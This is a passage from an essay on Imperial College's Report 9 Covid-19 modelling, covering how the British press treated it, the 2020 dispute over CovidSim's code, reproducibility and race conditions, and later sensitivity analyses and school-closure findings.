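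Report 9 itself encouraged the same reading. The team wrote that in the UK the conclusion in favour of suppression had "only been reached in the last few days", because of new data on intensive care from Italy and Britain.

### Who got the credit

Engelmann and colleagues found that almost all the newspapers attributed the change of policy to Imperial. Reuters' *Sobering COVID-19 study prompted UK to toughen approach* (2020) was more careful, and a few writers disagreed altogether.

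| Where | What changed the policy, according to the writer |
| --- | --- |
| Daily Mail | New modelling, which had "forced the Government to U-turn dramatically" |
| The Guardian, news | Imperial's modelling, together with similar work from the London School |
| The Telegraph, news | New data from Ferguson, who had advised the government to change course |
| Reuters | The Imperial study "helped", although a government source said the measures came only slightly earlier than planned |
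| The Sun | Johnson, who acted because the virus was spreading faster than his experts' models had suggested |
| Sherelle Jacobs, Telegraph columnist | A government that "lost its nerve" and gave up a correct strategy for an Imperial paper |
| Richard Horton in The Guardian | Advisers who had finally understood what had happened in China in January |

The dates in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence fit the word "helped" but not "forced", at least for the published paper. Vallance went too far in the other direction when he said the difference between the old and new policies was only "semantic". Paul Nuki of the Telegraph replied that this was hard to believe after reading the report.

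Later accounts differed on Report 9's role in the government's change of policy. On 26 March, Times Higher Education's *Coronavirus shines spotlight on science advice system in UK* (2020) accurately described the report as accompanying the change. A Guardian investigation from late April, now an exhibit in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, reported that people credited it with convincing the government. Ferguson had stressed to the newspaper that the report's figure of 250,000 deaths under mitigation was not new.

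### What the newspapers left out

Of the eight newspapers, only The Guardian mentioned the London School's results. None reported Riley's paper against mitigation or NHS England's admission that hospitals would not cope, but journalists can hardly be blamed for this, because the government had not released either.

But they could have known that the government's modellers had worked on both the old strategy and the new one. Engelmann and colleagues point out that reporters stopped mentioning this after 16 March. On 12 March, ministers had cited modelling as their reason to wait.

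The researchers write that the same modellers had "backed" herd immunity. This is only partly fair to Ferguson, who had recommended planned mitigation in February but also repeatedly warned officials how many deaths it would mean.

Most reporters also accepted the modellers' explanation that new figures from Italy had changed their advice. But Horton wrote that the science had been the same since January, and Devi Sridhar, a professor of public health at Edinburgh, pointed out that *The Lancet* had published Chinese data on intensive care on 24 January. The figures in Report 9 support them. Even if the team had not doubled its estimate of the need for intensive care that week, the best mitigation strategy would still have required about 30,000 beds at the peak, six times as many as the country had.

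### The Oxford model

In late March an Oxford group that included the epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta published its own model. Newspapers took the group to be suggesting that far more British people might already have caught the virus and become immune than other models indicated. If so, the epidemic was much closer to its end and the lockdown was less necessary.

Both groups could explain the same early deaths. If 400 people have died and the infection fatality ratio is 1%, about 40,000 people had caught the virus by the time those patients did. If the ratio is 0.01%, four million had. Finding out which is right requires tests of how many people have been infected. Imperial had some evidence of that kind from the flights that took foreigners home from Wuhan, but large British antibody surveys did not exist yet.

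Gupta still describes the disagreement as one about assumptions. In the interview *Professor Sunetra Gupta* (2025), she says that Imperial's simulations did much the same as a simple equation would have, but that the team was too confident about the 1% fatality rate and when the virus had arrived. She says her group emphasised that nobody could be certain of either.

The Guardian and the Daily Record reported the Oxford work cautiously. Newspapers may have been more receptive to models that matched their own view, since most had supported the lockdown that the Oxford group cast doubt on. But journalists also had good reasons for caution, because the Oxford suggestion depended on an untested fatality rate and, if wrong, could have persuaded people to ignore the rules. Engelmann and colleagues give the episode one sentence and cite two articles, which is too little evidence to distinguish between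 the two explanations.

When Jacobs attacked the Imperial paper in the Telegraph, she cited an unnamed "rival paper" which claimed that a few weeks of lockdown might be enough. She used it to show that scientists disagreed, and then supported a strategy that neither paper recommended. According to *Welcome to the era of vague news* (2022), a study of how the media used mathematics in the pandemic, some news items instead explained conflicting predictions by tracing them to different assumptions or variables.

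### Did newspapers trust the models because they agreed with them?

Engelmann and colleagues argue that newspapers had grown anxious about why Britain was not following Italy's example, and began to trust the modellers when the modellers recommended that it should. They conclude that the models did not earn their authority by predicting well.

On 14 March journalists were quoting experts who distrusted the government's models. By 17 March journalists were praising the modellers who had built those models, although no model had been tested against events in between.

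But the modellers had also published their work by then, as the newspapers had demanded, so openness rather than agreement could explain the newspapers' trust. Both changes happened on the same afternoon, so coverage of Report 9 cannot show which mattered more. Two other episodes offer slight evidence that agreement did. In early March, when newspapers had no quarrel with the policy, they accepted unpublished modelling. In late March, they were wary of the Oxford model, which was public but supported a different conclusion.

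This explanation does not fit Horton, who had wanted stricter measures since before the policy changed and still blamed the modellers for being late. He was harder to impress because he knew the Chinese evidence.

The researchers also claim that the modellers adapted to changing political and public feeling, but Riley put his case for suppression to the modelling committee on 10 March, when most newspapers still accepted the government's timing. A simpler explanation is that the journalists and the modellers were both watching Italy, and would have moved in the same direction even without influencing each other.

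The study also covers only print, so it leaves out the 12 February broadcast in which an interviewer worked out the figure of half a million deaths, and the arguments on social media. Because the researchers selected articles about modelling, they cannot tell how many readers saw only coverage that never mentioned it. Most of the quotations come from The Guardian, The Times and the Telegraph, and the researchers cite only one Sun article, so the findings are better supported for broadsheets than for tabloids. The researchers did not measure how readers responded. They are also less reliable on the government than on the press. They write that COBR first met about Covid-19 on 1 March, although ministers had discussed the virus there in January.

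By the end of March 2020, newspapers were printing phrases such as "flatten the curve" without explanation. When they quoted ministers using these phrases, they did not ask which strategy the phrases now referred to. Birks, in *Just Following the Science*, recalls that during the 2016 EU referendum campaign the minister Michael Gove said people had "had enough of experts". In March 2020 The Guardian quoted Gove, without comment, as saying that the government aimed to flatten the curve.

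### Ferguson as a public figure

After 16 March, journalists wrote about the modellers as people. The Guardian described Ferguson as a good scientist who could also communicate, and as a "workaholic" who kept working when he caught the virus. Reviewers praised a book on epidemics, published in February, by Adam Kucharski of the London School. On 25 March the Telegraph called Ferguson the "author of Government modelling on the pandemic", although other groups were also modelling it.

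The New Statesman later described a team that had warned of a lethal threat from mid-January and refined its model as data arrived from Lombardy. This is true, but it suggests that the work progressed steadily towards Report 9. In February, Ferguson had been recommending mitigation. Engelmann and colleagues noticed the same impression of steady progress in the newspapers of late March.

Media attention was awkward for government advisers. BBC News reported a message in which Hancock complained that it was "exceptionally unhelpful" when individual SAGE members made public comments, because it undermined everyone. Medley called media appearances a minefield. He told the Inquiry that scientists who advise the government independently can say what they like, but that much depends on people acting together in an epidemic. Ferguson says he felt torn between explaining his analysis and avoiding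 difficulties for Vallance and Whitty.

On 5 May 2020, immediately after a SAGE meeting, the Telegraph contacted Ferguson about a breach of lockdown rules. He and Vallance agreed that he should step back from SAGE, and he issued a statement of deep regret. He apologised again to the Inquiry three years later.

Ferguson stopped attending SAGE meetings, apart from one in January 2022 about the Omicron variant, but kept his access to its papers. People usually call this his resignation, which overstates the break. SAGE has no formal members, so he had no post there to resign. He stayed on the modelling committee and the other advisory groups, because he, Vallance and Angela McLean thought that only SAGE advised ministers directly. Over the following ten months he still joined more than a dozen small meetings with Vallance, Whitty or both.

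Neil Ferguson's breach of the lockdown rules was news because he had advised on them and newspapers had spent seven weeks presenting him as the man behind them. Readers who had accepted that account could easily conclude that he did not believe in the lockdown himself, though the breach had no bearing on whether the model was right.

Ferguson says that most of the media, especially science journalists, communicated modelling well, but that the Telegraph had a strongly "lockdown-sceptic" editorial line from March 2020. Among the Telegraph writers whom Engelmann and colleagues quote from that month, Jacobs fits this description, but Gulland and Nuki do not.

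Hostile coverage continued after the restrictions had ended. In February 2026 GB News reported criticism of Hallett's estimate that an earlier lockdown would have meant 23,000 fewer deaths. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) presents the objection of two professors, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, that the Inquiry had treated speculative modelling as settled historical fact. Their complaint about wording is reasonable, since nobody can observe what an earlier lockdown would have done. Near the top, the article states that the figure came from Ferguson's team. Newspapers had mentioned Ferguson in March 2020 to show that a number deserved attention, but here his name appeared in a story about why readers should doubt one.

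## Reproducibility and code quality: the examination of CovidSim

In March 2020 nobody outside Imperial could check Report 9 by running CovidSim, because the program was not public. A version appeared online at the end of April. Programmers found much to criticise, and for the next month newspapers and politicians argued about whether bad software had led to the lockdown.

Critics tended to treat four separate questions as one: whether the program is well written, whether it gives the same answer when run twice on the same inputs, whether an outsider can regenerate the paper's tables, and whether the program represents the epidemic correctly. A tidy, perfectly repeatable program would overstate deaths tenfold on every run if its infection fatality ratio were ten times too high, while a messy one that nobody else could use might still be accurate.

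### From a private file to a public program

On 22 March Ferguson wrote on Twitter that he had created the program more than 13 years earlier to model influenza pandemics, and that it consisted of "thousands of lines of undocumented C", meaning code in the C programming language with few notes to explain what each part did. *Better software, better COVID-19 research* (Jackson, 2020) reproduces his messages. Ferguson said that Microsoft and GitHub, a website where programmers share code, were helping his team to document and reorganise the program so that new users would not need several days of training, which the team had no time to give.

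John Carmack, an American programmer best known for video games, was one of the outside engineers. He described a single file of about 15,000 lines, developed over a decade, and said some of its functions looked as if a machine had translated them from Fortran, an older language. He also ran the code through tools that search for mistakes. According to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, he said the code "fared a lot better" than much modern code, and the bugs were mostly in parts that normal runs never reached.

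Imperial released the reworked program on GitHub in C++, under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. The program's public page, *CovidSim* by the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis, says that documentation is "currently sparse" and that the team cannot support users. Simulating the whole UK takes about 20 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers had in 2020.

People use the name CovidSim for both the March program, which stayed private, and the public one. In the University of Edinburgh study *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) noted that Imperial had not released the original code and described the public program as a re-creation of the model.

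Jackson saw a precedent in climate science. In 2007, after demands from bloggers, NASA released the program it used to calculate global temperature changes. Critics called it disorganised and full of bugs, said it would not run, and in some cases accused NASA of releasing something other than the real code. A separate project then rewrote the program so that the public could read and run it. Imperial soon faced almost the same complaints as NASA had.

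### The Lockdown Sceptics review

On 6 May 2020, the software engineer Derek Jones posted *Accuracy of COVID modeling code* (Jones, 2020) to a mailing list on system safety, asking people with the right expertise to review the new code. He mentioned that he had had little luck finding reviewers for Imperial's earlier models.

By the next day a much less friendly review was online at Lockdown Sceptics, a website that opposed the restrictions. Its author, writing as Sue Denim (a pun on "pseudonym"), claimed to have been a senior software engineer at Google. A South African column, Daily Friend's *Why the secrecy* (2020), summarised the review with approval. Denim's main complaint was that the program could give different results from identical inputs, and that Imperial's developers knew this and did not mind. Denim also wrote that results depended on the computer used, that there were no unit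 tests, that much of the code consisted of unexplained formulas, and that R0 was both an input and an output.

A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a case with a known answer. For CovidSim, a tester could give one person a force of infection of 0.2 a day and check that the chance of infection over six hours is about 5%. With a set of such tests, programmers can quickly see when a change has broken something. It was fair to criticise CovidSim for lacking them, and Jones had reason to want reviewers.

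The complaint about R0 was weaker, because a modeller can reasonably adjust contact rates to produce a chosen R0 and then measure the R0 of the simulated epidemic to check that the adjustment worked. But without documentation, a reader could not easily tell whether CovidSim did this.

Denim wanted Imperial to retract every paper based on the code and to start again with a team that did not include Ferguson. In a passage reprinted in Fuller Treacy Money's *Email of the day on the need for lockdowns*, Denim went further and proposed defunding academic epidemiology altogether. Denim thought insurers could do the work better because they employ engineers to test models and managers to decide whether a model is accurate enough to use. None of these proposals followed from the evidence in the review, which concerned one program.

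### "A buggy mess"

The Sunday Telegraph took up the criticism on 17 May. *Modelling behind lockdown was an unreliable buggy mess, claim experts* (Boland and Zolfagharifard, 2020) quoted David Richards, co-founder of the data company WANdisco, who said that a commercial firm would fire anyone for writing such code. In a column on the same page, Richards and his colleague Konstantin Boudnik suggested that the model could be the most devastating software mistake ever, worse than the error that destroyed the Mariner 1 spacecraft in 1962.

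Their column contained mistakes of its own. They wrote that the model appeared to be based on Fortran, which it was not. They probably took this from Carmack's remark that some functions looked like translated Fortran. The news article quoted that remark but left out his more favourable verdict. A forum user named boomzilla started the discussion *COVID-19 CovidSim Model* to ridicule the code, but one participant said that the Lockdown Sceptics review had quoted Carmack just as selectively. After reading Carmack's messages in full, the participant wrote that the code "suddenly sounds a lot less bad".

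Richards and Boudnik also asked why the government had not sought a second opinion. It had one, from the London School. Imperial's spokesman told the newspaper that several groups with different models had reached the same conclusion. He dismissed the "partisan reviews" of commentators with ideological motives and added that "epidemiology is not a branch of computer science". He had answered the claim that the lockdown depended on one program, but not the criticism of the program itself.

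In an article in the Telegraph that month, Matt Ridley, a science writer and Conservative peer, and David Davis, a Conservative MP, called the model a black box, "and a locked one at that". They reported that it gave different results on different machines, and even on the same machine with a different number of processors. They correctly said that Imperial had released "a reorganised program different from the version run on March 16", but they treated the faults that programmers had found in the new version as faults in the calculation of 16 March.

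Several critics added that Ferguson's forecasts of earlier epidemics had been far too high, which is a criticism of the epidemiology, not the code. Some cited only the upper limit of a forecast. Daily Friend, for example, wrote that Ferguson had said up to 50,000 people could die of mad cow disease. A reader comment under the blog post *So the real scandal is* quotes the abstract of the original paper, which gave a range of 50 to 50,000 deaths from infected beef.

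### One seed, two answers

A computer usually generates "random" numbers with a formula. The user supplies a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers. A program that uses the numbers in the same order will repeat a run exactly.

Suppose four people each have a 20% chance of catching the virus today, and that the program infects anyone whose number is below 0.20. The sequence begins 0.62, 0.18, 0.45, 0.09, 0.71. The table compares a run that starts at the beginning of the sequence with one in which the program has already used the first number for something else.

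| Person | Number in run 1 | Result | Number in run 2 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 0.62 | Not infected | 0.18 | Infected |
| Ben | 0.18 | Infected | 0.45 | Not infected |
| Cara | 0.45 | Not infected | 0.09 | Infected |
| Dan | 0.09 | Infected | 0.71 | Not infected |

Both runs use the same risks and the same seed, and neither is more correct than the other. The epidemics then differ because Anna and Ben have different families and colleagues to infect.

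Something similar caused the discrepancy that the Sunday Telegraph reported. Building the simulated population takes a long time, so the new version let users save it in a file and reuse it. Researchers at Edinburgh ran the same simulation with and without a saved population and found the results "quite different". A commenter on *Coronavirus days* (2020), a blog post by a writer familiar with climate models, traced this to the seed. The program set the seed once when it built a population and simulated the epidemic in one run, but set it again when it loaded a saved population, so the simulation used different random numbers.

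According to the commenter, the developers fixed this bug within two days of its being reported and diagnosed, and the outside engineers had introduced it when they added the option to save. If so, it cannot have affected Report 9. This account is plausible, but nobody outside Imperial can confirm it without the March program. Holsti, a programmer who discussed the review in an online newsgroup, agreed that the bug was an error but said it was not non-determinism, which means that a program can give different outputs from the same inputs. The program was treating two procedures differently when they should have been equivalent.

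A participant in boomzilla's discussion put the gap between the runs at 80,000 deaths. *Coronavirus days* suggested that the two simulated epidemics had taken off at different times. Later results from Rice and colleagues make this likely. When they changed the random numbers, total deaths varied by around 5%, but the peak of infections moved by around five days. If 15,000 people a day are dying near the peak, a five-day shift changes the running total by 75,000, even if both epidemics end with nearly the same number of deaths.

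### The race between threads

Another source of variation in CovidSim was truly non-deterministic. To save time, the program divides its work among threads, sequences of instructions that a computer carries out at the same time. On 5 May, the GitHub user tomgreen66 (2020) reported in *The codebase is deterministic* that an automatic checker had found "race conditions" in the code, places where the result depends on which thread gets there first.

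The differences between runs arose when the program assigned people to schools and workplaces. For example, two threads might be selecting staff for two offices from the same list, containing Anna, Ben, Cara and Dan, and both might select the second position. If the thread for the first office goes first, it takes Ben, the program moves Dan from the end of the list into the gap, and the second office gets Dan. If the other thread goes first, the second office gets Ben and the first gets Dan. The program allows only one thread at a time to change the list, which prevents data corruption but does not control which thread goes first.

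Wes Hinsley, one of Imperial's developers, replied that this did not matter because either arrangement of staff was equally valid and modellers run the simulation with many seeds. The race affected only the building of the population, so anybody who reused a saved population would get the same result with the same seed and number of threads. Using many threads also cut the time to build a population from hours to minutes.

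Tomgreen66 was not fully convinced, because one thread might calculate its choice from the length of the list just before another thread shortened it, which could bias the assignments very slightly. In a test with two threads, running that section without parallel processing did not slow the program. Hinsley answered that the benefit would be clearer for larger countries and on the 32-core machines his team normally used. By 19 May the developers had made the section run on a single thread because, Hinsley wrote, "misunderstanding and misuse" of the issue had continued.

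Results still depend on the number of threads, as Ridley and Davis had complained, because each thread has its own sequence of random numbers. Going from eight threads to sixteen gives people different numbers, much as the extra draw did in the example with Anna and Ben. The public page says that the program gives the same results if the user keeps both the seeds and the number of threads the same.

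### When the differences matter

In a second article, part of which a blogger reprinted as *An average of wrong is wrong* (2020), Denim attacked the idea that averaging many runs makes such problems harmless. Averaging removes only random errors. If a bug makes every school 10% too infectious, the death toll will be too high in nearly every run and in the average. Denim's principle is correct, and programmers have to check whether each bug pushes the results in one direction.

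Neither of the bugs described above obviously biased the results. Resetting the seed gives each person a different random number but the same risk, and the order in which threads arrive is unrelated to how infectious anybody is. The bias that tomgreen66 suspected would have affected who worked where, and tomgreen66 accepted that it would have very little effect on the final results. Denim also listed faulty shuffling and reads from memory that the program had never filled. Such bugs could bias results, but somebody would have needed to fix them and find that the averages changed to show that they had.

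Averaging over many runs was a poor defence of Report 9 because, according to Imperial, each result in the paper came from a single simulation. With variation of about 5%, the total of 510,000 deaths with no action could easily have come out as 485,000 or 535,000. Variation of that size does not affect the case against mitigation, under which patients would have needed twelve times the available intensive care beds. It does matter for small differences between neighbouring figures in the tables. Under general distancing with isolation and quarantine, for example, deaths ranged from 415,000 to 443,000 depending on the trigger, and some of that 7% difference may have been chance.

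Chance matters far more for local predictions. Rice and colleagues found that different towns had outbreaks in different runs, and that the timing for any one town was uncertain by months. Perfect repeatability would not make these predictions more reliable, because running the code again with the same seed would only reproduce the same outbreaks in the same towns.

*Coronavirus days* borrows a distinction from climate modelling between runs that agree to the last digit and runs that agree only statistically, with different weather but the same climate. Statistical agreement is enough for estimating a national death toll. Exact agreement is valuable mainly to programmers, because it lets them test their changes. If a program's results vary between identical runs, a programmer who tidies up a function and gets a different death toll cannot tell whether the tidying caused it.

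According to its documentation, Criptic, another scientific program that uses threads, must produce the same results when restarted from a saved file as when run without interruption. If CovidSim's developers had tested for this, they would have caught the seeding bug before Edinburgh did. They checked automatically after every change that single-threaded runs repeated exactly, but ran multi-threaded tests by hand because those needed so much time and memory.

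### Eglen's rerun

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, tested whether outsiders could regenerate the published tables. He had co-founded CODECHECK the year before to rerun the programs behind scientific papers. He ran it with Daniel Nüst and with funding from Mozilla, according to the Software Sustainability Institute's *Institute Fellow Stephen Eglen’s Codecheck initiative confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* (2020). A checker follows the authors' instructions, runs the code and publishes a certificate describing the outcome. Under CODECHECK's principles, checkers "record but don't investigate or fix".

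Eglen used the reworked program with input files for the paper's mitigation and suppression tables. He and Kacper Kornet reran all the simulations on "fawcett", the high-performance computer of Cambridge's mathematics faculty, according to DAMTP, Eglen's department there. CODECHECK (2020) published the result as certificate 2020-010 on 29 May, 12 days after the Sunday Telegraph described the figures as "impossible to replicate".

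Eglen's summary files were identical to the ones Ferguson had supplied after running the reworked program himself. Eglen's numbers differed slightly from the tables printed in March, "mostly under 5%". According to the certificate, they differed because the program was now deterministic, the population files were slightly different, and each new figure was an average of ten runs where Report 9 had used one. Single runs vary by about 5% anyway, so this was about as close as anyone could have expected.

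Imperial put the files online on 1 June in *CovidSim Report 9* (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, 2020) so that others could repeat the exercise.

Eglen did not review the epidemiology, as the University of Cambridge noted in its announcement. Chawla (2020), in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*, a news story in *Nature*, also reported that the test was not a review of the simulation's scientific accuracy. Nor did the test measure how well the code was written. An outsider can successfully run a badly organised program, and a mistake in a formula will give the same wrong answer whoever runs it.

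Rice and colleagues repeated the mitigation tables a few months later, also with ten runs for each figure, and got essentially the same results. They also read the input files and found that the one for the best mitigation package plus closures did not close the universities, although Report 9 says that three quarters of them close. Eglen's procedure would not have revealed this, because running the files as supplied reproduces whatever settings they contain.

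The discrepancy does not overturn the finding that closures added deaths, because the later rebound caused those deaths. But the paper did not accurately describe one of the scenarios that its readers found hardest to understand.

### What the reworked program can establish

The March program is still private, so nobody outside Imperial can rerun the calculation that ministers' advisers saw. The best available evidence is that the new program gives nearly the same tables. Engineers fixed bugs during the clean-up, and if one of those bugs had badly distorted Report 9, the repaired program should have given noticeably different answers.

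Comparing the two versions could not expose an error that survived the clean-up, though, because it would be in both. The strongest protection is to do the calculation another way. Anyone can roughly reproduce the death total for no action by hand, so a serious bug there is very unlikely. The effects of closing schools or quarantining households can't be checked by hand. The London School's separate model and Imperial's own simpler one support the overall conclusion about hospitals, but not every entry in the tables.

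Imperial could have avoided much of this uncertainty by publishing the original file alongside the tidied version. The Spectator Australia reported Ferguson's explanation that the old code was largely undocumented and would make little sense to outsiders. That is a good reason to publish a better version as well, but a poor reason to withhold the original, since outsiders could still have run the two side by side.

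CODECHECK (2020) certified the London School's study of the same measures in the UK on 9 April, seven weeks before it certified Imperial's. Modellers under the same pressure could therefore open their code to an independent check within weeks.

### Standards for research software

Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at the University of Oxford, reviewed the dispute in a blog post for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. He thought the criticism of the team's engineering was perhaps justified, but that the model "was not fundamentally flawed". "The code is not pretty", he wrote, but that did not make it wrong. He considered the lack of comments, the single huge file and the assumptions that readers would have to work out from the code to be mostly matters of appearance. He took more seriously the charge that the program could not repeat its results, because science requires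 reproducibility.

The critics had a stronger case about buried assumptions than Wooldridge implied with the word "appearance". Someone who wants to challenge the assumption that household contacts rise by 50% when schools close must first find it. Richards and Boudnik also said that good practice would have been to divide the file into about 500, so that programmers could test each component before assembling the whole, as a car factory does. When all the parts of a program depend on one another, a change to one can affect any other.

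Ferguson replied, Wooldridge reports, that there had been no time, and that a more formal approach would have delayed the report when delay meant more deaths. This is convincing for the first two weeks of March, but it does not explain the previous 13 years, during which his group had used versions of the program for influenza research and the government had come to depend on modelling in emergencies. A critic quoted in *Imperial College model used to justify UK and U.S. lockdowns*, on the conservative American site Legal Insurrection, said that everyone who releases code has a duty to document it, and pointed out that public money had supported the work throughout.

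The usual explanation is that universities reward papers rather than software. Wooldridge notes that scientists often write a program to produce one set of results and then abandon it, seldom expecting anybody else to read it. Even Denim, in the second article, said that the problem was "processes not people" and that Imperial's programmers would soon improve in a well-run software company. Denim wanted funders to make open code a condition of grants. That proposal does not depend on one's view of lockdown, and many scientists would support it.

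Denim also quoted a reinsurance worker who said that the firm always used two internal models, plus an outside view for major decisions. This was a sensible standard, and SAGE had roughly met it. Nigel Shadbolt, chairman of the Open Data Institute, told Telegraph readers that having a variety of models was valuable, especially when policymakers could use them to explore different assumptions.

Wooldridge thought the country should develop a national pandemic model before the next emergency and let outsiders test it openly. He argued that the cost would be trivial compared with that of a single day of pandemic and shutdown. He also wanted programming tools that make a model's assumptions easy to see, and better methods for checking such models against real data. How well CovidSim matches real data depends more on its inputs than on its code.

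Imperial changed its practice. Imperial College London's *United States COVID-19 model passes Codecheck* reports that in June 2020 Eglen certified the group's study of the epidemic in American states. *Reproducible parallel inference and simulation of stochastic state space models* describes the group's later tools, which generate the fast code that modellers used to write by hand and use random numbers that stay reproducible when many simulations run in parallel.

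## Robustness and accuracy: how far the numbers could be relied on

Eglen at Cambridge and the Edinburgh group both ran CovidSim and got nearly the same tables as Imperial had published in March 2020. They used the same inputs, so their reruns could not test whether those inputs were right, or how much the projected death tolls would change if some were slightly wrong.

### Robust numbers and robust conclusions

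A result is accurate if it is close to what happens. It is robust if it changes little when the modeller makes reasonable changes to the assumptions or switches to another model. A result can be reproducible without being accurate or robust. Suppose a modeller assumes that new measures will bring R down to 0.9, and calculates that 1,000 infected people will lead to about 350 new infections in the tenth round of transmission. Anyone who repeats the calculation will get 350. But if the measures work slightly less well and R is 1.1, the answer is about 2,600.

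Report 9's death tolls for suppression are much more sensitive to R0 than its total for no action, because the measures hold R close to 1. Raising R0 from 2.4 to 2.6 increases deaths by 8% if nobody acts, but by 38%, from 8,700 to 12,000, under all four measures with the lowest trigger.

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) stated in *Report 9* that the relative effectiveness of the policies hardly changed when they varied R0 between 2.0 and 2.6 and the infection fatality ratio (IFR) between 0.25% and 1%. This is good support for their argument against mitigation, even if the numbers behind it are not robust. However, they reported no such test for the assumed effect of each measure, such as the 75% cut in community contacts under general distancing.

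### Three inputs out of 940

*The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) provided the missing test of how uncertainty affected the model's predictions. The researchers worked at institutes in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland as part of a Royal Society programme on pandemic modelling, and Ferguson answered their questions.

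Imperial never published the March program, but Edeling's team ran it. They reproduced Report 9's results exactly on Microsoft's Azure cloud service but not on a Linux machine, and did not investigate the difference because Imperial no longer supported that version. Their result is more direct evidence than Eglen's about the calculation that the government's advisers saw, because Eglen had only the reworked program.

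They did the rest of their work on the public version, using a sensitivity analysis to test which inputs affected the results most. They counted 940 inputs, many of which were not used to simulate Covid-19, such as the vaccination settings. With advice from Imperial's developers, they picked 60 to vary in trial rounds and kept the 19 that mattered most. They gave each of the 19 a range of plausible values, all equally likely, and ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios included all four suppression measures, because that package was closest to what the UK did.

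Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other.

| Input | Report 9 | Range tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of community contacts that remain under general distancing | 25% | 15% to 35% |
| Delay before people with symptoms isolate | 1 day | 0.5 to 3.5 days |
| Latent period (time from infection to becoming infectious) | 4.6 days | 3 to 6 days |

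The latent period mattered most at the start of the epidemic, and only briefly. The other two depend on how people behave. CWI's *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in Covid-19 pandemic simulations* (2021) pointed out that governments can influence this behaviour. When Edeling's team changed only the random seeds, which critics had argued about in May 2020, the results varied far less than when they changed the inputs.

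Report 9 gives 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario, in which R0 was 2.4 and distancing and closures started at 60 intensive care admissions a week and stopped at 15. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost twice as high, and a few combinations of inputs led to five or six times as many deaths. In the looser scenario, with an R0 of 2.6 and triggers of 400 and 300, a single run with Report 9's inputs reached about 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With other plausible inputs, the total reached 50,000 in less than 200 days.

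In both scenarios, Report 9's single figure for deaths lay near the bottom of the 68% interval, the range that contains 68% of the results. If equal shares of the results fall above and below that range, about five in six combinations of inputs led to more deaths than Report 9 gave.

They also compared the spread of the inputs with that of the deaths, measuring each as a percentage of its average. The inputs varied by about 20%. Deaths varied by about 61% in the stricter scenario and 39% in the looser one, so CovidSim magnified the uncertainty about threefold in the first and twofold in the second. The stricter scenario is less robust because its average number of deaths is low and a few runs produced far more.

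The ranges were partly a matter of judgement, and some lay mostly or entirely on one side of Report 9's own values. Report 9 assumed that people with symptoms isolate after one day, and five sixths of the range that Edeling's team tested consisted of longer delays. This probably helps to explain why most of their runs produced more deaths. By contrast, Report 9 assumed that half of households would comply with quarantine, and the tested range ran from 50% to 90%, so every change raised compliance. Ferguson's team had described their assumptions about the measures as mostly pessimistic, which was true of household quarantine but probably not of the delay before isolation.

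The intervals still leave out several sources of uncertainty. The IFR was not among the 19 inputs, and Edeling's team held R0 and the triggers constant within each scenario. CovidSim also did not explicitly model hospitals and care homes, where many people caught the virus. Imperial's real uncertainty in March 2020 was therefore wider than the spread of the 3,000 runs. Edeling and colleagues tested only suppression, so their results have little bearing on the projection of half a million deaths without action or on the argument that mitigation would overwhelm the hospitals.

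### Recht's criticism

In *Into the Waves* (21 October 2026), Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, used this study in a wider attack on Report 9. He wrote that Edeling's team had found "the 20,000-deaths forecast" at the lower boundary of the 68% interval and well below the average. He added that it was as if Imperial had chosen its inputs to make its policy look as good as possible.

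He is right about where Report 9's figures lay, but neither scenario in the study had 20,000 deaths. Ferguson gave MPs that figure after the stay-at-home order, and Report 9 has no single estimate for suppression.

There is little evidence that the team chose its inputs to flatter its policy. Of the three inputs that mattered most, only the delay before isolation was well away from the middle of its range, and a team with that motive would be unlikely to have published suppression scenarios with 120,000 deaths. Recht also wrote that almost all of the 900-odd inputs were unknown. This overstates the problem, because many of them were irrelevant and a handful produced most of the uncertainty.

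His complaint that the paper had no error bars is much stronger. Readers could see how deaths changed with R0 and the triggers, but had no way to tell that each figure was one draw from a wide and lopsided range. Edeling and colleagues make the same criticism more mildly. In their example, a single run may stay below a limit, such as the number of intensive care beds, even if the same model often exceeds it with slightly different inputs.

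### School closures and later waves

Physicists in Edinburgh led by Ken Rice and Graeme Ackland wanted to explain a surprising result in Report 9, that closing schools and universities on top of the best mitigation package would lead to more deaths. They kept the inputs of March 2020 and separated deaths while the measures were in force from later deaths. *The effect of school closures on COVID mortality* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020), the manuscript of their *BMJ* paper, gives these figures for an R0 of 2.4 and measures that start after 100 intensive care cases.

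| Mitigation measures | Deaths by the end of the main measures | Deaths in total | Peak ICU beds during the measures | Peak ICU beds overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation and household quarantine | 252,000 | 355,000 | 87,000 | 87,000 |
| The same, with distancing of over-70s | 177,000 | 262,000 | 62,000 | 62,000 |
| The same, with distancing of over-70s and closures | 75,000 | 357,000 | 33,000 | 51,000 |
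| Isolation, quarantine and general distancing | 21,000 | 440,000 | 8,000 | 115,000 |

Without closures, there is one large wave. It mostly infects younger people while the over-70s are distancing, and many of the young are immune by the time the over-70s start mixing again. With closures, the first wave is small, so most people are still susceptible when schools reopen, and a second wave spreads among the young. A month after the other measures end, the over-70s stop distancing and meet many more infectious people than they would have without the closures. This causes a third wave, the deadliest.

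Rice's team tested whether the extra deaths came from children infecting their parents and grandparents at home. Raising infection within households to as much as double made hardly any difference to the effect of the closures.

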